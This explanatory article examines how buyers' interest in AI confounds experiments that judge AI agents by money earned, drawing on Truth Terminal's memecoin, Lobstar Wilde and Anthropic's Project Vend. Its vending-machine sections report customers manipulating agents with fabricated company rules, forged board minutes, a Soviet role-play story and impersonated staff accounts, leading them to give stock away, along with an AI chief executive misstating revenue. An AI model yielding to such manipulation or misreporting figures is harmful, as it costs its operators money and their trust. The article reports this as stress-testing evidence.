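# Novelty demand as a confound in AI agent earning experiments

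## What is novelty demand, and why does it matter in an earning test?

An earning test judges an AI agent (a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) by the money it makes in a real market. Developers have put such agents in charge of social media accounts, vending machines and shops, and some people paid them because they were AIs. Novelty demand means purchases or other payments that people would not have made if an ordinary seller had made the same offer. The rest is ordinary demand. If an earning test counts the two together, an agent can appear to have business skill when people were paying for the novelty of dealing with an AI.

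Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, faced this objection within two weeks of opening in spring 2026. Its owners had given an AI manager, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In *On Running a Real Business*, written on the shop's thirteenth day, Luna quoted sceptics on the technology forum Hacker News as saying the sales only proved "people find AI interesting". Luna answered "True!" and added that curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease.

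### Suleyman's test

The best-known earning test is the Modern Turing Test, which Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind and now head of Microsoft AI, proposed in an essay for MIT Technology Review in July 2023. An agent has to follow the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", and do so "with just a $100,000 investment". Suleyman offered it as a successor to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Chatbots had become fluent enough to make Turing's test less useful, and Suleyman told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2023) reported, that it was "totally unclear" whether passing it was a meaningful milestone.

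Carrying out this short instruction takes many steps. Suleyman, quoted at the time by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), said the agent would research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns with minimal oversight. A more concrete press account, reproduced in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), has the agent look for an opening in e-commerce, draw up blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba, write the listing and sell the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts.

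Suleyman wanted to know what a system can do, rather than what it can say. An agent that passed would count as "artificial capable intelligence", his term for programs that achieve complex goals with little human help. Strangers will spend a million dollars only if somebody has chosen a product they want, had it made at a workable cost and delivered it, so the profit is evidence that the agent did these things well. Kenny Easwaran, a Language Log reader, commented under the post that anyone or anything that can *reliably* turn $100,000 into a million will quickly amass a great deal of wealth and power. Profit that depends on novelty may not be reliable, because buyers' curiosity about the first AI shopkeeper may not extend to the fiftieth.

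Suleyman has restated the test several times, and the wording has loosened:

- The 2023 book *The Coming Wave* has "on Amazon" where the essay has "on a retail web platform". The LessWrong *Book review* quotes the passage together with its forecast, which was success with a few minor human interventions within a year and probably full autonomy within three to five.
- In a summary of the book's ideas, Bhaskar and Suleyman, in *The Coming Wave*, ask only that an AI make a million dollars on the internet on its own.
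- In an interview for the newsletter Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, Suleyman asked whether an agent with $100,000 in starting capital can deliver "a 10X return on investment".
- In January 2026 he asked whether an agent can "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million", as Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported.

The word "legally" rules out fraud and theft. The January wording omits the earlier retail platform and deadline of a few months, so it no longer suggests that the agent must make and sell a product.

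None of these versions specifies who may be a customer. The Amazon wording happened to give some protection against novelty demand, because a shopper who searches there for a garlic press compares it with other garlic presses and seldom asks who runs the seller's account. That protection was partial, since an agent in charge of its own marketing could advertise that it is an AI. Under the shorter wording, "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million", an agent could succeed through gifts from admirers or a token that fans trade among themselves, as well as by selling garlic presses.

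Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on a site where users bet on future events, tried to make the test precise but left the same gap. It asked whether a system would pass by August 2026. It specified net income, so a million dollars in sales would not be enough, and allowed twelve months. It also limited the human role. The AI may hire a designer, for instance, but must itself decide whether the design is good enough. No rule covers buyers, so an agent could pass even if all its income came from people charmed by the idea of an AI merchant.

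The gap already affects what people conclude. The newsletter Metatrends said that the Modern Turing Test "is already being passed" and cited Truth Terminal as proof. Truth Terminal is an AI account on the social network X that became rich on paper after it promoted a cryptocurrency token. The agent the newsletter describes sold no product and dealt with no manufacturer. People sent it money and bid up a token it talked about because they found it fascinating.

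### A definition by counterfactual

In statistics, a confound is a second cause of a measured result that an observer can mistake for the cause being tested. For example, patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better because they expect to, and a trial that ignores this will attribute that improvement to the drug. In an earning test, the cause being tested is the agent's competence, and buyers' interest in AI is a second cause of the agent's revenue.

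We can separate novelty demand from ordinary demand, in principle, by imagining an unremarkable seller offering the same goods at the same prices with the same service. The revenue that seller would still have earned is ordinary demand, and the rest of the agent's revenue is novelty demand. The definition depends on what buyers would have done, not on the agent's intentions or the buyers' satisfaction. A purchase that delights the buyer is still novelty demand if they made it only because the seller was an AI.

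The same shop can attract both kinds of customer. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that some visitors to Andon Market had gone out of their way to see the experiment, while others learned of it as they walked in. If a passer-by who had never heard of Luna bought a birthday card, the sale was probably ordinary demand. But if a woman crosses the city to talk to the AI and leaves with a candle she happens to like, her purchase is novelty demand by the definition. She wanted the candle for its own sake, but she would not have visited an ordinary shop on that street. An ordinary shopkeeper would have had to pay for advertising to attract her.

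The thought experiment doesn't work for some products. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop stocks tea, chocolate, stationery and vinyl records, as well as its own branded merchandise. We can easily picture another shop selling the same chocolate, but a shirt with an AI-run store's name on it has no ordinary equivalent, because the seller's identity is a large part of what the customer is buying.

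### Operator and label

Let Y(operator, label) be a venture's profit over a fixed period. The operator is whoever makes the decisions, either an AI or a human. The label is what buyers know or believe about the operator, either AI or ordinary. The label may not match the operator, since a person could run a shop under a sign that credits an AI, and an AI could run one that customers take for a family business. There are therefore four possible profits for the same premises and starting capital.

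The operator effect is the change in earnings from having an AI instead of a human take the decisions while the label stays the same, for example Y(AI, ordinary) − Y(human, ordinary). The label effect is the change in earnings from the AI label while the operator stays the same, for example Y(AI, AI label) − Y(AI, ordinary). Profit is a better measure than revenue here because a label can alter costs too. Free press coverage replaces paid advertising. The label effect can also be negative, since some people dislike the whole idea; the words "It feels dystopian" stand in the headline of Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’: Can Luna do it better than a human?*

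In the usual earning test, experimenters observe only one of the four values, Y(AI, AI label). Andon Market, for example, told customers that it was run by an AI. Moneywise described a welcome sign reading "First AI run store!!!", and the shop's home page advertised San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique above a list of its press coverage. We therefore can't observe what the same decisions would have earned without the AI label. The invented figures below describe two shops with the same observed profit.

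| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Y(AI, AI label), observed | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Y(AI, ordinary) | $35,000 | −$10,000 |
| Y(human, AI label) | $25,000 | $70,000 |
| Y(human, ordinary) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Operator effect | +$15,000 | −$30,000 |
| Label effect | +$5,000 | +$50,000 |

The books of shops A and B show the same $40,000. In shop A, the AI is a better manager than the human and the sign hardly matters. In shop B, the AI is a much worse manager and would lose money without the sign.

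Comparing the AI's shop with an ordinary one run by a person does not separate the operator effect from the label effect. The difference Y(AI, AI label) − Y(human, ordinary) is the sum of the two effects, and it is $20,000 in both columns. To isolate one effect, the comparison must hold either the operator or the label fixed. A commenter on Hacker News argued that nobody, perhaps not even the staff, should know the store is AI-run, because the novelty would drive demand. That design would measure Y(AI, ordinary), and comparing the result with an ordinary human-run shop would isolate the operator effect.

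Suleyman's test measures whether an agent reaches $1 million, with no human shopkeeper for comparison, so the relevant quantity is Y(AI, ordinary) alone. Y(AI, AI label) overstates that quantity whenever the label effect is positive. A failure is therefore easier to interpret than a success. If an AI-run shop loses money even with curious buyers, it would have lost at least as much without them, unless the label drove away more business than it attracted. This is relevant to Andon Market, which a headline at Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described as having no customers and losing money fast by September 2026.

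### Four kinds of payer

"Curiosity" covers several motives, and they behave differently over time.

The **curious buyer** wants the experience of dealing with an AI and buys something while doing so. Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident whom Axios met in the shop, already knew the concept and came to test the system's limits by trying to haggle over prices. Visitors like him add to profit only if they buy something. Their interest probably fades with repetition, since most people need the experience only once.

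The **speculator** may have no interest in the AI at all. He buys because he expects other people's curiosity to push the price up, and he plans to sell to them. He needs something he can resell, usually a memecoin, which is a crypto token that has no claim on any income and whose price depends on attention and resale. GOAT, the token that Truth Terminal promoted, is the standard example. Because each speculator is betting on the next buyer, speculators can turn a modest amount of real curiosity into many times as much demand, and they can leave within hours.

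**Related parties** are people or companies with ties to the experiment, such as the developer's staff, investors and business partners. Suppose an engineer at the company that built the agent buys ten candles to cheer the project on. The sale meets the definition of novelty demand because an ordinary shop would not have made it, though curiosity has little to do with the purchase. Hiding the AI label from the public would not remove the sale, since insiders know who the operator is. Insiders may also have a stake in the result, so a careful experimenter would analyze their purchases separately, even when an insider simply needed a candle.

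The **giver** expects no goods in return. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent Truth Terminal a grant of $50,000 in bitcoin because, according to Metatrends, he found it compelling. Human fundraisers and founders also receive gifts and grants, so a donation to an AI is not automatically novelty demand. It counts as novelty demand if an ordinary person making the same appeal would not have received it. An account that posted Truth Terminal's jokes under a human name would be unlikely to receive $50,000 from a stranger.

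Novelty demand is easy to confuse with two other reasons to doubt earnings stories. One is hidden human help, where people made decisions credited to the AI. This concern led one sceptic to ask Luna for logs separating human decisions from its own. The other is luck, where an average operator happened to have a hit. A Language Log reader raised this possibility by asking how many failed products there are for each one-hit wonder.

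## Where did the money come from when AI accounts promoted memecoins?

Truth Terminal, the X account that Metatrends said had passed Suleyman's test, got its wealth from a grant from Marc Andreessen and from tokens that strangers sent to its wallet. The price of those tokens depended largely on speculators.

### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released the AI bot Truth Terminal in spring 2024 to post shock humour, memes and existential musings, according to The Information. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that he built it by fine-tuning (further training) the open language model Llama 70b through conversations with a version of another model, Claude Opus. The training data also included a paper he had written with an AI about how language models could invent and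 spread joke religions. CryptoSlate's *Autonomous AI agent earns $500,000 in crypto after spurring memecoin movement* traces the bot's favourite theme, a mock religion called the "Goatse Gospel", to that paper. The religion was built on a vulgar internet meme from the 1990s.

The account initially had a few dozen followers. In the summer Andreessen followed it and began joking with it in public, and in July he sent it the $50,000 in bitcoin, which he described as an unconditional research grant. The bot had also pitched him a future token that only people who had engaged enough with the account could buy. The Defiant reported that this pitch led users to "farm" interactions with the bot, so part of its early audience was hoping for a token months before one existed.

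On 10 October 2024 somebody launched Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website for creating memecoins. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* identifies the creator only by a username. Andreessen denied owning any GOAT or having any connection to it. The bot endorsed the token at once, without prompting from Ayrey according to The Information. CryptoSlate reported that the bot neither traded nor promoted tokens, but this conflicts with several other accounts of the endorsement.

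Another X user prompted the bot to create a wallet, and people quickly sent tokens to it. By 15 October, the wallet held more than 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, and roughly $21,000 of other memecoins, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). GOAT's market capitalization, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, passed $500 million within ten days of the launch. It peaked at $1.3 billion in November and had fallen to $510 million by 19 December, according to Fortune (2024).

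Ayrey controlled the bot's money. In a statement reproduced in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he said he managed its wallet, would transfer it to a trust or similar body, and would leave its tokens alone until he had set up transparent governance. He also held 1.25 million GOAT that people had given him. It is less clear how independently the bot wrote its posts. Ayrey said it wrote them without his intervention, but Blockworks reported that he approved them before they appeared. Both statements can be true if he chose which posts to publish but did not edit them.

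Ayrey also seems to have made the main investment decision on record. He privately sold the project's holdings of Fartcoin, another memecoin, on the condition that the buyer "held responsibly", according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. CoinGape, a minor crypto outlet, reported that the sale took place on 21 January 2025 and that the proceeds went into more GOAT.

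### How attention becomes a token price

A memecoin pays no income, so its holders can profit only by selling to later buyers at a higher price. When a strange AI account draws attention to a coin, some of its readers buy it and push up the price. The rise gives traders and news sites a reason to mention the coin, which brings in more buyers. When new buyers stop arriving, holders who want to sell have to accept a lower price, and the falling price leads others to sell.

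Launch platforms automate the first stage. On Virtuals, where developers create AI agents with their own tokens, the software sells each new token along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy more. Once the token's total value reaches a threshold, trading moves to a liquidity pool, a shared stock of tokens and money that anyone can trade against. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes these mechanics as part of a study of 11 agent treasuries and their token holders.

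Suppose a bonding curve sells the first 1,000 tokens at one cent each, the next 1,000 at two cents each, and so on. Ada buys the first 1,000 for $10. An AI account then praises the token, and nine other people buy 1,000 each, the last of them at ten cents. The ten buyers have paid $550 in total, but the market capitalization is $1,000, because it values all 10,000 tokens at the latest price of ten cents. Ada sells her tokens back to the curve for $100 and makes $90. The others paid $540 and only $450 is left for them, so their combined loss equals Ada's profit.

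A promoter can share in such gains without buying anything, because holders have a reason to give tokens away. Someone who gives one million of their ten million tokens to a popular account breaks even if the account's attention raises the price by just over 11%, since the remaining nine million are then worth as much as the original ten million were. Arkham suggested that people may have sent Truth Terminal other memecoins for marketing purposes, and CryptoSlate attributed the transfers to people who wanted to exploit its perceived influence. Such gifts resemble payments for advertising. A human celebrity with the same following might have received some of them too, so part of this money may not have been novelty demand, although the following may have depended on the AI label.

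Some launches also send a share of trading fees to the promoter's wallet, so the promoter earns money on every trade, whether the price rises or falls.

Yu and colleagues estimated the gains and losses of 287,946 wallets in the Truth Terminal market through February 2026. About 54% of the wallets lost money and 36% made money. The median result was a loss of one cent, so many of the stakes were probably tiny. The top 1% of winning wallets took 78% of all gains. As a group, the holders were $24.1 million ahead, counting unsold tokens at their market price. These figures are approximate because the researchers inferred trades from daily balances, which meant counting a gifted token as a purchase at that day's price.

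### What the bot's tokens were worth

IQ.wiki valued the bot's 1.93 million GOAT at more than $832,000, or about $0.43 each. That is a paper value, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The same number of tokens has had very different paper values since:

| Date | Price of one GOAT | Paper value of 1.93 million GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | $0.33 | $635,000 |
| About 22 October 2024 | $0.43 | $832,000 |
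| 17 November 2024 (peak) | $1.36 | $2.6 million |
| 19 December 2024 | $0.51 | $980,000 |
| August 2026 | $0.014 | $27,000 |

The peak price comes from CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* and the August 2026 price from CoinGecko. At the 2026 price, the tokens are worth about 3% of the $832,000 valuation and less than Andreessen's original grant. The table uses a fixed number of tokens, but the wallet's contents changed. Yu and colleagues valued all of Truth Terminal's assets at $17,485 on 30 November 2025, though they may not have been able to link every wallet to the project.

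Even a correct paper value overstates what a seller would receive, because each sale lowers the price for the next. In the commonest kind of liquidity pool, the software keeps the number of tokens T multiplied by the number of dollars D constant, and the price of a token is D/T. Someone who sells s tokens receives

s × (D/T) × 1/(1 + s/T).

The first two factors give the paper value. The last is the fraction of that value the seller receives, which shrinks as the sale grows relative to the pool. Selling as many tokens as the pool already holds brings in half the paper value.

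When GOAT's market capitalization was $18.85 million, CoinMarketCap listed its liquidity as 7.64% of that, or $1.44 million. If we treat this as one pool with half its value in dollars, it held about 38 million GOAT and $720,000. A sale of 1.93 million GOAT would then have brought in about 95% of its paper value. But holders of a token valued at $18.85 million could together have taken out no more than $720,000 unless new buyers or orders on other exchanges supplied more money.

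The formula also leaves out how traders might have reacted to a sale by Truth Terminal. Its wallet was public and traders associated the coin with the bot, so a large sale could have scared off the buyers who kept the price up. The $832,000 valuation therefore assumed a sale that the bot's role as promoter made difficult.

### Agents with money to multiply

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent launched in February 2026, was closer in form to Suleyman's test. Its creator Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave it a crypto wallet holding $50,000, an X account and the goal of becoming a millionaire. Soon after launch, strangers created a token named after the bot and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the wallet also received trading fees from the token.

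The agent may have reached its target on paper within a day. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) valued the wallet at $1.1 million, including $661,000 in the bot's fan-made token. The outlet is small and the figure is unconfirmed. If the figure is right, about 60% of the wallet's value was in a token that existed only because people had heard of the experiment.

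An accident then showed how much part of that fortune would sell for. An X user asked the bot for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain), supposedly to treat an uncle who had caught tetanus from a lobster. The bot meant to send about $300 in tokens, but a crash had erased its working memory of how many it owned, and it sent all 53 million, worth about $441,000 on paper. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000, about 9% of their paper value. In the pool formula, that discount corresponds to a sale about ten times as large as the pool's own stock of tokens.

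Giving away its largest asset by mistake made Lobstar Wilde more famous. Within 24 hours, the token's market capitalization reached roughly $13 million, with about $42 million in trading volume. By the end of the weekend, the bot's wallet was reportedly back above $300,000, which SolanaFloor attributed to trading fees and renewed interest. The same mistake would have left an ordinary business poorer, but Lobstar Wilde's balance recovered because people found the mistake entertaining. The balance is therefore poor evidence of how well the agent handled money.

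The largest agent token of the period belonged to ai16z, a fund with a trading agent called Eliza. The token peaked at $2.7 billion in January 2025, while the fund's own assets never exceeded $23 million, so buyers were valuing the token at more than 100 times the money the agent could invest. The same ratio is below one for established protocols in decentralized finance. The people behind Eliza told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

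Across all 11 projects in the study, including Truth Terminal and ai16z, the treasuries were up $34.3 million at the latest count, while the 925,323 token holders had lost a total of $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen by an average of 93% from their highs. SOL, which a cautious investor could have held instead, fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period. The agent tokens also peaked at nearly the same time, in late 2024 and early 2025. This timing fits shared excitement about AI agents better than it fits buyers responding to each agent's results, which should have spread the peaks out more.

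Public blockchain records show which wallet made a trade, but not whether a program or a person initiated it, so we can't tell from them how much of this activity the AIs carried out. Yu and colleagues could not verify that the agents acted autonomously, even those whose wallets were public.

### Can a label alone move a price?

Financial economists studied a similar question during the dotcom boom, when companies added ".com" to their names. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) used an event study to compare these companies' share returns with the returns otherwise expected. Over the ten days around the name change announcement, the shares gained about 74% more than expected. The effect was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and it did not fade afterwards. The same managers were running the same companies, so the study comes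 close to measuring the effect of a label with the operator held fixed.

Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, also found that prices rose after such announcements, but the rise was significantly larger when a company changed its strategy along with its name, so investors in that sample paid some attention to substance. After the crash of 2000, companies that removed ".com" from their names gained about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement, according to Rau's website.

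The nearest equivalent for AI is the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) compared 16 AI-themed tokens with 15 of the largest other tokens. It used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison tokens so that their movements before the launch run parallel to those of the AI tokens, then attributes any later gap to the launch. The AI tokens gained an extra 10.7% to 15.6% in one month and 35.5% to 41.3% in two. In a broader group of 86 tokens, whose link to AI was often looser, the significant effects over the same periods were smaller, at 5.7% to 6.9% and 9.8% to 13.2%.

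None of these tokens had a direct connection to ChatGPT. Google searches about AI became a useful indicator of their prices only after ChatGPT launched, which suggests that public attention was moving the market. However, the study doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label as cleanly as the dotcom work does, because many of the projects did work on AI, and an investor could reasonably have concluded from ChatGPT that their technology had better prospects.

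GOAT had a more direct test in October 2024, when a typing error in one of Truth Terminal's posts made traders suspect that a human was writing them. The price fell by 50% in a single day, according to BeInCrypto's *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, and partly recovered after Ayrey explained the error as a limitation of the model. The traders' belief about who wrote the posts had changed, while the coin and the earlier posts were the same as the day before. Some holders may have sold because they feared a fraud, and others because the price was already falling, so we can't treat the whole 50% as the value of the AI label. But the fall would be hard to explain if buyers didn't care whether the author was an AI.

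### Did the posts do the persuading?

The opposing reading is that Truth Terminal was good at promotion, and that buyers responded more to its jokes and invented religion than to its being a machine. Blockworks noted that Solana has millions of memecoins, nearly all of them half-baked attempts to exploit some current event. GOAT stood out because the bot had spent months building a mythology before the coin appeared. The AI label alone did not guarantee success. Developers had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals by September 2025, all with some claim to the label, but few of their tokens became valuable.

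Several facts count against giving the posts most of the credit. The bot was already posting in its distinctive style when it had only a few dozen followers, and the crowd arrived after Andreessen took notice. Blockworks reported that investors justified choosing GOAT on the grounds that the meme had been "months in the making by AI agents", a reason that concerns authorship as much as quality. Turbo, a 2023 memecoin, had no posting bot at all. Rhett Mankind, a digital artist in Australia, launched it with $69 and told people that GPT-4 had supplied the instructions and much of the code. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported that it reached a market capitalization of $77 million. A human promoter with an AI story could evidently bring a coin to a high valuation, although Turbo is one success picked from an unknown number of failures.

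The two explanations also overlap, since a joke about wanting to escape one's creators is funnier when a machine appears to be making it. Whether winning an audience this way counts as an economic skill is a separate question. An experimenter could test how much the AI label contributed by running Truth Terminal's posts under a human name and seeing whether they drew a comparable following. The experimenter could also have a comedian secretly write for an account labeled as an AI. If the coin promoted by that account did as well as the one Truth Terminal promoted, the AI's writing had little to do with the money.

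Every GOAT trade on the blockchain has a time stamp, so a researcher could also compare how the price moved after the bot's individual posts, after posts by Andreessen and other celebrities, and after news about whether a human was in control. Large movements after the bot's most inventive posts, and small ones after news about its authorship, would support the view that its writing persuaded buyers. The 50% fall in October is evidence against that view, but it is only one day of data.

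## Who bought from the AI-run vending machines?

Many GOAT buyers hoped to resell it. Customers of AI-run vending machines bought drinks, snacks and metal cubes for themselves, so their payments look more like ordinary trade. But most of these customers worked for AI companies, and in the best-known case they worked for the company that developed the model running the shop.

### A shop for Anthropic's staff

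The AI company Anthropic began Project Vend in its San Francisco office in March 2025 with Andon Labs, the start-up that later opened Andon Market. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said that a vending machine in a good location gets customers even if its operator is bad at the job, while a new online shop would probably go unnoticed. The founders told Latent Space's *Reality* that they expected vandals to damage a machine in a public place, so they asked Anthropic, already a client, for space.

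The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. A copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it. Its instructions were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes and write emails, although the emails could not reach the outside world. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

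Anthropic's employees requested products and haggled over prices on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of them questioned a 25% staff discount, arguing that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The figure was probably rhetorical, but the shop was in a private office and had little access to other customers. Almost all of its sales were therefore related-party revenue, and a test that excluded those buyers would have almost no sales to measure.

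### From loss to profit

The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Inc., and lost money. A headline at ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, put the loss at $200. Anthropic reported that the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a Sumo Citrus. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One customer persuaded it to abolish the codes, but it brought them back within days.

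For the second phase, Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius received customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Two more AI agents joined it: Seymour Cash, a chief executive who set sales targets and decided on financial requests, and Clothius, who designed custom merchandise. By December 2025 there were two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared.

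Sales were small. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a third-quarter target of $15,000. The same message understated the remaining gap by about $64, so the agent's figures can't replace proper accounts. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), seven machines at AI and AI-adjacent companies had sold just over $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people by late August, or about $2,000 per machine and $28 per person. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly intervened. Either most of the improvement that Anthropic described in December came after August, or the profits were too small for Andon Labs to call meaningful.

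The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, seems to have contributed little to the improvement. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became more realistic.

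### Which sales would an ordinary seller have made?

An ordinary vending machine does not take special orders, so comparing Claudius with one would measure the value of the ordering service along with the effect of the AI label. A closer comparison is a human colleague who runs the same fridge, takes the same requests on Slack and charges the same prices. Anthropic did not publish a survey of why people bought things, so the answers below are judgements.

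| Purchase | Ordinary vending machine | Human taking orders on Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Common snacks and drinks | Yes | Yes |
| Imported food, such as Dutch chocolate milk | Rarely | Probably |
| Clothing and stress balls with Anthropic's name | No | Probably |
| Tungsten cubes below cost | No | Some, as bargains |
| Tungsten cubes at a profit | No | Uncertain |
| Hats with the AI shop's name | No | Few |

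The tungsten cubes are the most obvious candidates for novelty demand. An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke. Others followed, and soon almost every desk had one, according to Lewis-Kraus in *What Is Claude?*. Part of the appeal was presumably that an AI snack seller would agree to order them. But the cubes were also cheap, and a fashion can spread through an office whoever runs the shop. In phase two, the shop made a profit on some types of cube, which became easier once Andon Labs bought a laser machine and could engrave logos itself. So some people were willing to pay more than the cubes cost the shop, although a cube with a logo is a different product from a plain one.

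Merchandise sales more plausibly reflect ordinary demand. The most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it, and many of Clothius's designs earned a decent profit. Technology workers expect branded clothing from their employers, but Lewis-Kraus reported that Anthropic bans nearly all of it for security reasons. The vending machine may have been one of the few places where staff could get any. If so, a human shopkeeper with permission to sell the same shirts would have done well too. The appeal of hats with the shop's own name, "Vendings and Stuff", depended more on the experiment, and Claudius sold them very cheaply.

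Everyday drinks were not necessarily a safer source of income. Claudius charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero that staff could get for free from the fridge beside it, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. A human seller would have faced the same competition and might have concluded that only special orders were worth stocking.

In Anthropic's best-known example of a missed opportunity, someone offered Claudius $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and Anthropic counted this as a failure to make a profit. An able shopkeeper would have taken the money, but the offer was probably a joke or a test of the agent, since a person who can order the drink for $15 has little reason to offer a human colleague $100. If an ordinary seller could have charged $25, only $10 of the potential $85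 profit would have come from ordinary demand.

### Customers who cost money

Curious customers raise revenue, but they can lower profit. Suppose the AI label leads to n extra sales at an average price p, with an average cost c. Suppose customers also obtain discounts worth d on things they would have bought anyway, because they enjoy bargaining with an AI. The label effect on profit is then

n(p − c) − d.

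In an invented example, 30 colleagues buy cubes for $35 each that cost the shop $40 each, so revenue rises by $1,050 and profit falls by $150. If regular customers also talk the agent into $100 of discounts on their snacks, the AI-run label raises sales by $950 and lowers profit by $250. The first phase followed the same pattern. Lewis-Kraus reported that an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes reduced Claudius's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

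Employees tried to exploit the AI agents. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a colleague got $200 out of Claudius by claiming it had already promised a discount. Other staff tried to buy gold bars below their market value. Andon Labs recorded several attempts a day at each site to trick the agents, and acknowledged that this made the experiment less realistic.

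These losses required both a gullible operator and customers who wanted to exploit it. The following invented monthly profits show what can happen when the AI label affects the two operators differently:

| | Ordinary label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | $200 | $400 |
| AI operator | $100 | −$150 |

The label adds $200 for the human, who benefits from curious customers and refuses their sillier requests, but it costs the AI $250 because the AI grants those requests. Someone who saw only the bottom right figure would conclude that the AI can't run a shop, even though it would make a small profit from customers who just wanted a drink. A loss by an AI-run shop is therefore weaker evidence of incompetence when its customers are trying to make it fail.

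Still, the agent's gullibility was a real weakness. Any business that deals with strangers will meet some who try to cheat it. Letting an AI manage a business would be risky if the AI were safe only while nobody knew it was an AI.

People also kept the worst mistakes out of the accounts, so the published profits describe an AI shopkeeper with people on hand to limit its losses. During a "happy hour" at one site, an agent offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, which it let the buyer pay out of the new credit. When the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance, it estimated the cost of the promotion at about $493,000, against revenue of $40. The agent later cancelled orders from the sale. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but a human still had to approve purchases and nobody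 placed the order.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

By late 2025, Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking Claudius, so the company offered a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, who ran the trial, described it in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The trial lasted three weeks from mid-November and began with a balance of $1,000. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and recorded what was inside. Payment relied on trust and a makeshift security camera.

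The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from Anthropic's phase one. While only a handful of people had access, it refused to order a PlayStation 5 or sell cigarettes. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists. One reporter tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after more than 140 messages between them, it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist made up a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may be why the headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars.

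The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, and for a while it refused special requests and price cuts. The reporter behind the Soviet story then produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius concluded that they were probably fake, but after some discussion Seymour Cash accepted them, and everything became free again.

The journalists had no stake in Anthropic, so they were not related parties as its employees were. But they differed from ordinary customers because Anthropic had invited them to find faults, and a spectacular failure made a better article than a month of ordinary snack sales. Once everything was free, demand could not be used to estimate what people would have paid.

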